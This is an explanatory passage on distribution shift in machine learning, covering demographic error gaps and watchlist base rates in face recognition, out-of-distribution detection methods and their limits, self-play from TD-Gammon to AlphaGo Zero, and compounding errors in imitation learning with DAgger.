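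NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Missed matches often come from the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False matches between people of the same group occur even in excellent portraits, and can arise when the group was too rare in the training data. This is the subpopulation shift described earlier, in which a group that was rare in training is common in use. Better cameras would help with missed matches but would not remove these false matches.

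NIST makes a similar reply to Canmetin and colleagues. It accepts that its images don't include every kind of poor quality, but says its critics are wrong to assume that high error rates require bad pictures. Poor quality raises the rate of missed matches, but it may widen or narrow the gaps in false matches, depending on the algorithm.

There is good evidence that developers can narrow the gaps. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the most accurate search algorithms in the 2019 study already had "undetectable" differences in false positives. NIST says that some developers have addressed the problem since then, and one algorithm has at most a threefold gap. But NIST still describes leading algorithms as generally distributing errors unevenly. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the disparities persist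 in one-to-one results.

These comparisons group people by sex, age and region of birth, so they would not show how well a system recognizes people with facial differences, such as a large birthmark or burn scars, who are spread across all the groups. NIST does warn that any substantial change in a person's appearance can cause a missed match, which would include changes from an injury or operation.

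### Ten people on a watchlist

Using a camera to find wanted people in a crowd is also difficult because almost nobody in the crowd is wanted. Suppose 10,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on a watchlist. If the system detects 90% of the listed people and gives a false alert for 0.1% of the others, it produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Fewer than half of its alerts are correct, even though it handles 99.9% of passers-by correctly.

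In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of passers-by are on the list, the system detects a fraction $d$ of them, and it gives a false alert for a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.001. If only one listed person walked past instead of ten, the share would drop from 47% to about 8% with no change in the recognizer.

If detection falls to 70% and false alerts rise to 0.5%, there are 7 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only one alert in eight is correct. The system still handles 99.5% of passers-by correctly, so a high accuracy figure doesn't show that a watchlist's alerts are reliable.

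Several changes can produce about 50 false alerts, and they have different remedies. The table compares three, with invented figures.

| Situation | Detected | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Less familiar images | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Watchlist five times longer | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
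| Lower threshold | 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

Only the second row shows a distribution shift. The photographs have changed, and the recognizer has become worse at separating listed people from others. A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone, but it does not affect a listed person's score against their own photograph. This assumes that the system compares each entry separately and that the same ten listed people walk past. Lowering the threshold increases both correct and false alerts, so a threshold change alone can't explain a fall in detection alongside a rise in false alerts.

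In practice, a shift in the population can show up as a badly set threshold. A supplier usually recommends a threshold based on its own trials, and NIST warns that the people in those trials may differ from the people at the new site. If the site has more people from a group with a high false match rate, both on the list and in the crowd, there will be more false alerts than the supplier predicted. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, though this increases missed matches for everyone.

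The make-up of the database also affects the number of false positives. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm with a false match rate of one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. If operators search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they can expect about 200 false positives for the women and 8 for the men, although it contains fewer women.

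In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after finding that the system in its stores had generated thousands of false matches. That number alone is not enough to determine whether the images, the match threshold or the watchlist was most at fault.

Canmetin and colleagues also criticize benchmarks for being too small. NIST's largest mugshot test uses about 12 million faces, whereas some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. A system can fail at that scale even if none of the images are unfamiliar.

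### Trials on London's streets

The best-known street results come from trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review in which only 8 of 42 matches (19%) could be confirmed as correct. Benchmark accuracies, by comparison, are up to 99.95%.

The benchmark figure is a share of all tests, most of which are easy, while the London figure is a share of alerts. In the example above, the first system handled 99.9% of people correctly but was wrong in more than half of its alerts. The London result therefore does not show that accuracy fell from 99.95% to 19%.

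Only 14 of the other 34 matches were shown to be wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray reported in their 2019 review that operators dismissed 16 as not credible and officers lost 4 people in the crowd. Officers stopped 22 people in total, including those 14, so 36% of the alerts checked in the street were correct, after operators had already removed the least convincing ones.

Police systems have improved since then. A National Physical Laboratory study published in 2023 tested the Metropolitan Police's newer system. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and the recommended threshold, the system detected 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. In the crowd of 10,000, these rates would produce about 9 true alerts and 2 false ones.

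This test took place in live settings, which partly addresses the complaint about clean images. But Canmetin and colleagues note that it included too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although schoolchildren have been among those stopped. NIST finds more false positives among the very young, so this gap is serious.

### Treating a match as proof

A false match harms someone only when a person or another system acts on it. NIST notes that if police search without a threshold for someone who is not in the database, every candidate the system returns is wrong. Investigators then need other evidence to clear those candidates, and a better recognizer would only find closer lookalikes.

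In 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a surveillance camera image. According to Canmetin and colleagues, police later admitted that the image's poor quality had caused the mistake. The false match is plausibly a case of distribution shift, but it was not the only evidence police used. Before the arrest, they showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams after watching the recording but had not witnessed the theft.

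Such a choice adds little to the software's result. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the recording, so anyone comparing his photograph with the same recording was likely to notice the resemblance. An alibi or a phone record would have been independent evidence, because neither depends on his appearance.

Live systems leave less time for such checks. In 2024, a camera in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, as a suspect. Police stopped him, and he described the encounter as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

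## Whether a recognizer can tell that an input is unfamiliar

If a face recognizer could flag unfamiliar photographs, police would have a reason to check a match before stopping anyone. The simplest warning signal is the highest softmax probability, which researchers call the network's confidence. Confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar images, but on some it is nearly 100%.

### Confidence far from the training data

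The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −98, −99 and −100 for cat, dog and horse give the same 67% probability of a cat as scores of 2, 1 and 0. An unfamiliar object can match all three animals badly and still get high confidence, as long as one score is a few points above the others.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made "fooling images" that exploit this weakness. Their program altered images at random and kept a new version whenever the network gave it a higher confidence for some category than it had given any earlier image. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

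ImageNet was harder. When the program altered pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 categories reached 99%. When it altered formulas that draw regular patterns, the median was 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the objects in the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

The team then retrained the digit network with the fooling images as an extra category. The network learned to classify those images correctly, but the program could always generate new ones that fooled it. Because these images were made to fool the network, they don't show how often an ordinary unfamiliar photograph gets a high-confidence label.

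Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. It covers networks that replace negative results with zero, known as ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiply all the numbers in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for category $k$ is

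$$o_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gaps between the scores therefore keep growing. If the constants $a_k$ are zero and the scores start at 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the input by ten gives 20, 10 and 0, and the confidence rises from 67% to over 99.99%. For almost every starting input it approaches 100%, provided that no two categories have the same $v_k$ in the region.

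Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 had 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the network still had over 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

Ordinary unfamiliar pictures give less extreme results. The network's average confidence was 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small pictures in other categories. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar.

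### Four ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest one uses the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The energy score also takes account of how large the scores are overall, which the softmax ignores. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

$$s(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(o_k)$$

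The energy score is 2.41 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, but −97.59 for scores of −98, −99 and −100. It does not solve the problem of inputs far from the data, because such an input can produce scores of 20, 10 and 0, which give an energy score of 20.

Other detectors measure distance in embedding space. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance. A developer runs the training images through the network and computes the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each category, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how embeddings vary around those averages. A new image with embedding $e(x)$ then gets the score

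$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose an embedding consists of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first number adds 25 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer adds images that belong to none of the categories and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them. With $K$ categories, the loss is

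$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct category of a familiar image $x$, $x'$ is an outlier and $w$ sets how much the outliers count. The second term is smallest when every category gets a probability of $1/K$. Hein and colleagues trained a variant with noise as the outliers. Average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten categories, and accuracy on familiar images did not suffer. Confidence on house numbers also dropped, to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76.4%.

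### Benchmark results

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. A lower FPR@95 is better.

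The table's results come from two sources. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) tests detectors, including ASH, on ResNet-50. ASH simplifies the network's internal signals before computing an energy score. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each image with the names of the familiar categories and with a list of other words. An image that fits the other words better counts as unfamiliar.

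| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | CLIP with other words | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLIP with other words | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet | Close-ups of textures | CLIP with other words | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (similar objects) | CLIP with other words | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Three very different datasets | ASH | 95.7% | 19.5% |
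| ImageNet | Two similar datasets | Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 65.7% |

The same CLIP detector is nearly perfect on digits but accepts most NINCO images as familiar. Outlier exposure can instead do worse on inputs that are very different from the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR@95 for outlier exposure of 30.7% on similar datasets and 54.8% on very different ones, perhaps because the training outliers resembled the similar datasets.

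Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from a different collection, so a detector might respond to how the pictures were gathered. To avoid this, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's own validation images for mistakes. They found 655 photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination, DINOv3 with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, had a false-positive rate of 64.4% at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95). Models that match images to text did not get below 51%.

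A recognizer that accepts 64.4% of images of this kind and rejects about 5% of familiar images would reject about 536 images from a stream of 10,000 familiar images and 100 of this kind. About 500 of the rejected images would be familiar, and about 64 of the unfamiliar images would be accepted.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from learning the look of a particular dataset. They fitted detectors on examples of unfamiliar images, then tested them on other images from the same dataset and on a dataset left out of the fitting. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a linear detector that used the whole embedding had an AUROC of 94.5% on the same dataset and 74.7% on the left-out one. A simple distance-based score that needed no unfamiliar examples reached 80.8%, so the fitting made detection of new datasets worse. On ImageNet, the linear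 detector fell from 98.9% to 91.7%, still better than the simple score's 89.1%. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many researchers do, did not inflate the results.

A faulty benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, got an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC on the same test was 91.1%.

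### Why unfamiliar images can be more likely

A generative model trained on familiar images can fail to detect unfamiliar ones, though it seems better suited to this task than a classifier. It estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of an image, so a detector could reject images with low density. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that models trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

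Even a perfect model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned exactly that distribution. The log density of a picture is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. For a typical familiar picture, that sum is about 3,072. For unfamiliar pictures with less contrast, whose numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum is only about 768, so their log density is higher by about 1,152.

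A uniform grey picture, with every number at zero, would have the highest density, although the familiar distribution would almost never produce one. Pictures with ordinary contrast each have a lower density, but there are so many more of them that together they account for nearly all of the probability. Statisticians call these pictures the typical set. The distinction suggests rejecting pictures whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low.

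Researchers disagree about whether this explains the failures of real models. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. The example with low-contrast pictures shows only that better estimates would not always be enough.

### When detection is learnable

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any training procedure could be sure to succeed with only familiar examples. They call detection learnable if one procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best rule in a given family. The procedure must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

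*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a condition that must hold for each of those pairs:

$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs, $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, $R$ is the overall loss, and "inf" means the lowest value that any rule $h$ in the family can reach. In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as two rules that each specialise in one kind.

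This condition fails when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. Suppose there is one familiar category, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar but look exactly like the familiar ones. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right side of the condition is zero. But every rule is wrong half the time. Therefore, no procedure can succeed on all possible pairs of distributions.

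Detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. With one familiar category, a finite set of possible inputs and some technical conditions, it is learnable only if the family of rules available to the recognizer contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Any other missing rule might be the one needed for some distribution of unfamiliar inputs. A network of fixed size cannot represent every rule for sorting all possible images. These are worst-case results, though, and a developer who knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect may still be able to detect them.

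### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call out-of-distribution detection with ordinary classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise". Low confidence means that a network does not clearly favour one known category, and a large embedding distance means that the input's features are unusual, but neither means that the input comes from a different distribution.

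In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same embeddings as cats, because telling cats from vehicles does not require features that separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Confidence-based methods can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, because familiar photographs that contain several objects often get low confidence. Li and colleagues found that these methods had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating such photographs from unfamiliar ones.

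Researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how well any detector could do. Even with embeddings from a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult dataset was more than five points below 100%. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

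Much of the remaining error came from detectors using many irrelevant directions in the embedding. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But choosing them required using the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one dataset worked worse on others.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. In one experiment, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on familiar categories under changed conditions by over 10%. Adding an "other" category helped only with inputs that resembled the "other" examples used in training. When the familiar categories were keyboards and porcupines and the "other" examples were cups and skyscrapers, the network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.

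Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density models. If $q(x)$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is unfamiliar:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A model of familiar images supplies only $p(x)$, the density of those images. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar values has an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data terribly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the detector now treats larger values as more unfamiliar.

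Balachandran describes the study of faulty benchmarks as complementary to this criticism. Some dramatic failures disappear once researchers correct the test. But in 19 corrected settings, a classifier trained on inputs labelled as familiar or unfamiliar separated the two with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. This supports the claim that the information needed to tell them apart is often present, but a detector does not learn to use it from familiar examples alone.

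Another reply is to change the goal of the system. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes judging it on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, by whether it filters out unreliable answers. Guérin and colleagues similarly propose asking only whether an answer is correct. Rejecting an ambiguous photograph of something familiar can then count as a success, which answers part of the criticism. Changing the goal does not help when the network confidently classifies a dog as a cat.

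The criticism is strongest for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. Digits or textures from a different distribution usually have unusual features too, so a detector can work well on them even if it only measures how unusual the features are. Even then, its score does not show what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that scores for different kinds of shift overlap heavily, so an owner can't tell from a low score whether to fix the camera or add a category.

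### Faces that nobody could recognize

A face recognizer computes an embedding for each face it detects, even one too blurred or dark for anyone to identify. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that the embeddings of such faces lie close together, regardless of who the person is or what degraded the image. They degraded 1,000 faces in a set of 10,000 with blur, low resolution, coverings and other changes, then grouped the embeddings by similarity. One cluster was more than a hundred times larger than any other.

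The team uses distance from this cluster as a recognizability score:

$$e = 1 - f_{\text{UI}} \cdot f$$

where $f$ is the embedding of a face and $f_{\text{UI}}$ the average embedding of the unrecognizable ones, both scaled to length one. If either photograph in a pair scores below 0.60, the system returns "unsure". In the main test, the team counted "unsure" as "different people".

With the match threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000, the share of same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejected fell from 45.4% to 18.9%. Refusing to match unrecognizable faces reduces wrong rejections because these faces have similar embeddings even when they belong to different people, which forces the threshold up. Once the system excludes them, it can use a lower threshold for the remaining pairs. When the limit was one false match in 1,000, the share of wrong rejections fell only from 7.1%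 to 6.7%.

This score measures whether a face is recognizable, not whether it is familiar. A sharp portrait of someone from a group that was rare in training would probably lie far from the cluster, so the score would give no warning of the false matches that NIST finds even among excellent portraits.

Low scores can mislead too. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that poor quality scores did not always predict failed matches in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A border gate that refuses every low-scoring photograph may therefore turn away travellers it could have recognized. Deng and colleagues note that recognizability depends on the observer, whether a person or an algorithm, so an owner who installs a better recognizer should also test whether the old cut-off is still suitable.

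## The argument from fragile recognizers to training without labelled sets

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can at best stop a recognizer from answering. It does not help the recognizer get those inputs right. Some researchers therefore want to change where the training data come from. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Recognizers fail on inputs that their training data did not cover.
2. No fixed labelled set can cover every input that a recognizer will receive.
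3. A learner that produces its own data, by acting in a game, a simulator or the real world, can cover more of them.
4. Such a learner should therefore be less fragile.

### Dropping the labels or dropping the fixed set

"Training without labelled sets" can mean training without human labels or training without a fixed dataset, and a developer can do either without the other. In self-supervised learning, the developer keeps a fixed dataset but doesn't use human labels. For instance, the developer might hide a word in each sentence and train the model to predict it. A developer can also let the dataset grow as the learner acts, with or without people supplying the right answers.

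| | Fixed collection | Collection grows as the learner acts |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the answers | An ordinary ImageNet classifier | A driving program that a human teacher corrects |
| No human answers | The pretraining of DINOv3 | A program that plays a game against itself |

The argument supports only the right-hand column. Removing the labels from a million photographs does not fill the gaps in the collection. Training without labels does make a larger collection affordable, because nobody has to be paid to label it, and a larger collection may have fewer gaps. But cheaper labelling would have the same advantage.

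### Do the premises hold?

Gaps in the training data explain many but not all failures. The cow-and-camel photographs included some with swapped backgrounds, and the training points in Gilmer's experiment came from all over both spheres, yet a recognizer could still make mistakes in both cases. A learner that gathered more data of the same kind could fail in the same ways.

Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra write in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that it is "impossible to label everything in the world". That is true, but a border gate needs to recognize only the faces of the people who use it. Its owner can also collect the photographs on which the system fails, have people label them, and retrain the system. The labelled set then grows, but every example in it still has a human label.

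Whether a learner covers more by producing its own data depends on how it behaves and how fast it can practise. In a 2019 feature for *Nature*, reprinted by Portside as *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, Douglas Heaven reported that AlphaZero played more than 20 million training games each of Go, chess and shogi in just over a day. Jeff Mahler, co-founder of a robotics company, said a single robot would need years to collect tens of millions of data points. Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning, replied that robots need little supervision, so many of them could practise around the clock.

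Even plentiful data of this kind do not guarantee robustness. Heaven describes programs that learned Atari games by trial and error, producing their own training data as they played. Sandy Huang and colleagues made them lose by adding one or two random pixels to the screen. Adam Gleave and colleagues found that a simulated footballer could no longer score once the goalkeeper began collapsing on the ground.

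### Self-play in backgammon

Self-play is older than deep learning. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) traces it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program in 1959 and Donald Michie's tic-tac-toe learner in 1961. The first major success of self-play was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s.

TD-Gammon's neural network takes a board position and estimates how likely each result of the game is. After every roll of the dice, the program scores all the positions that the player could move to and picks the best one. The same network plays both sides. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, each move also changes the weights $w$:

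$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. If the estimated chance that White wins rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the formula raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The number $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, determines how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. The program therefore needs the rules of backgammon but no expert to say which moves are good.

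Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. A self-taught network without those descriptions roughly equalled Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Self-taught networks that were given the descriptions became far stronger. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

Self-play also covered strategies that experts had neglected. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. After top players tried it in tournaments, the old move virtually disappeared.

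But Tesauro gives part of the credit to the dice, which force the program into positions it would not otherwise reach. He warns that in a game without chance, a program could keep to a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go. Pollack and Blair write that self-playing learners usually develop "eccentric and brittle strategies" that do badly against experts. If the argument for training without labelled sets is right, self-generated data should reduce this brittleness.

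Pollack and Blair replaced Tesauro's training method with a much cruder one to find out what had made backgammon different. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that had learned from expert preferences. Networks that trained against a fixed opponent did worse than those that trained against themselves.

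An opponent that improves with the learner therefore seems to help. But Pollack and Blair think the game itself also contributed greatly, because a lucky roll can change who is winning until late in the game. A learner that acts reaches unfamiliar situations when something forces it into them, as the dice do in backgammon. Games without chance need another source of variety, such as random starting positions.

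### The reasons the pioneers gave

Samuel's self-play program came more than 50 years before Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, so fear of fragile recognizers can't have been the original reason for self-play. Tesauro wanted to explore new ideas in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. He also distrusted expert labels, because expert judgement had proved very hard to put into a program and backgammon players had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

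*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives similar reasons for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, entirely through self-play. Expert data are often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, it argues, and may limit how good a system can become. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Their team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught one but lost to it. The result supports the concern that expert data limit performance, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because a player can copy experts faithfully and still play worse than someone with better ideas.

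The reasons given for self-supervised learning vary. LeCun and Misra call supervised learning a bottleneck for building more general models, and point out that some tasks, such as translation for languages with few resources, lack enough labelled data. They hope that learning from far more data will give machines something like common sense, including knowledge of rarer cases. Their example of fragility is a system trained on many labelled images of cows that may still fail to recognize a cow lying on a beach. TechTalks' *Meta’s Yann LeCun on his vision for human-level AI* (2022) objects that supervised learning takes human effort and that its models cannot improve themselves.

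According to VentureBeat, LeCun thinks current systems need many labelled examples and cope badly with out-of-distribution data because they lack common sense. If both problems have this same cause, removing the labels would not by itself cure the fragility. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, also lists the need for too much labelled data and the weakness under changes in distribution as separate shortcomings.

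Yoshua Bengio comes closest to making the full argument. He told Heaven that deep networks don't have a good model of which features matter, and that learning about cause and effect requires "agents that do things in the world". In Heaven's example, a system trained on flat pictures of a beer can may not learn that the can is a cylinder, so an unusual angle can fool it. A system that could move around the can or turn it over might learn its shape. In the abstract of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Turing Lecture*, Bengio also argues from the mistakes of current systems for agents that explore without supervision.

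The other researchers Heaven cites support the argument less well. Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted machines that "create their own data through their own actions", but the reason Heaven quotes is that they will be more powerful than pattern recognition, which Schmidhuber calls extremely powerful already. François Chollet did argue from brittleness, which he thought could not be fixed in deep networks. But his remedy was to have the networks write their own algorithms, which is compatible with any source of training data.

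The historical claim that fragile recognizers motivated training without labelled sets is right about some of the calls around 2019 for agents that explore, but wrong about the best-known self-play programs. Fragility was one of several reasons for self-supervised learning.

### A driver who never leaves the centre of the road

Fragility did directly change how researchers train systems that copy an expert's actions. In behaviour cloning, a developer records what an expert observes and does, then trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to predict the expert's action from each observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the policy's actions affect its later inputs. A driving program changes its view of the road whenever it steers, much as Seldin's congestion predictor changed the traffic it was predicting.

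An early example is ALVINN, a small network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a first version trained on 1,200 simulated road images, because it would have been hard to collect real ones with enough variety. The paper also warns that a network trained on real driving would need to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next version, which learned from a human driver in about five minutes. Good drivers stay near the centre, so the camera never recorded the view from the edge. To imitate a van that had gone off course, Pomerleau's program shifted and rotated each image in 14 ways, by up to 1.25 metres and six degrees. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver had been heading. The trained network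 could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not trained on.

This supplied the missing recoveries but left other gaps in the training data. On one dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. The shifted images varied the van's position, but the ditch was on the right in all of them.

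### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the mathematics of this problem. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a task with $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert $\pi^*$ visits, then

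$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from the worst case. The policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most about $\varepsilon$ at each. That mistake may take the policy into situations the expert never visited, where it could be wrong at all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them.

With an error rate of 0.1%, a policy that recovers at once from each mistake makes 0.1 wrong decisions on average over 100 steering decisions, or 20 seconds of driving at five decisions a second. A policy that never recovers makes about 4.9. On a drive twice as long, the average doubles to 0.2 for the policy that recovers and nearly quadruples, to about 18.8, for the one that doesn't.

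Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a policy whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it visits itself:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ may be as large as $T$ if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, which removes the advantage.

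Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is meant to keep the error rate low in those situations. The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy performs the task while the expert labels each situation with the action the policy should have taken. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the process.

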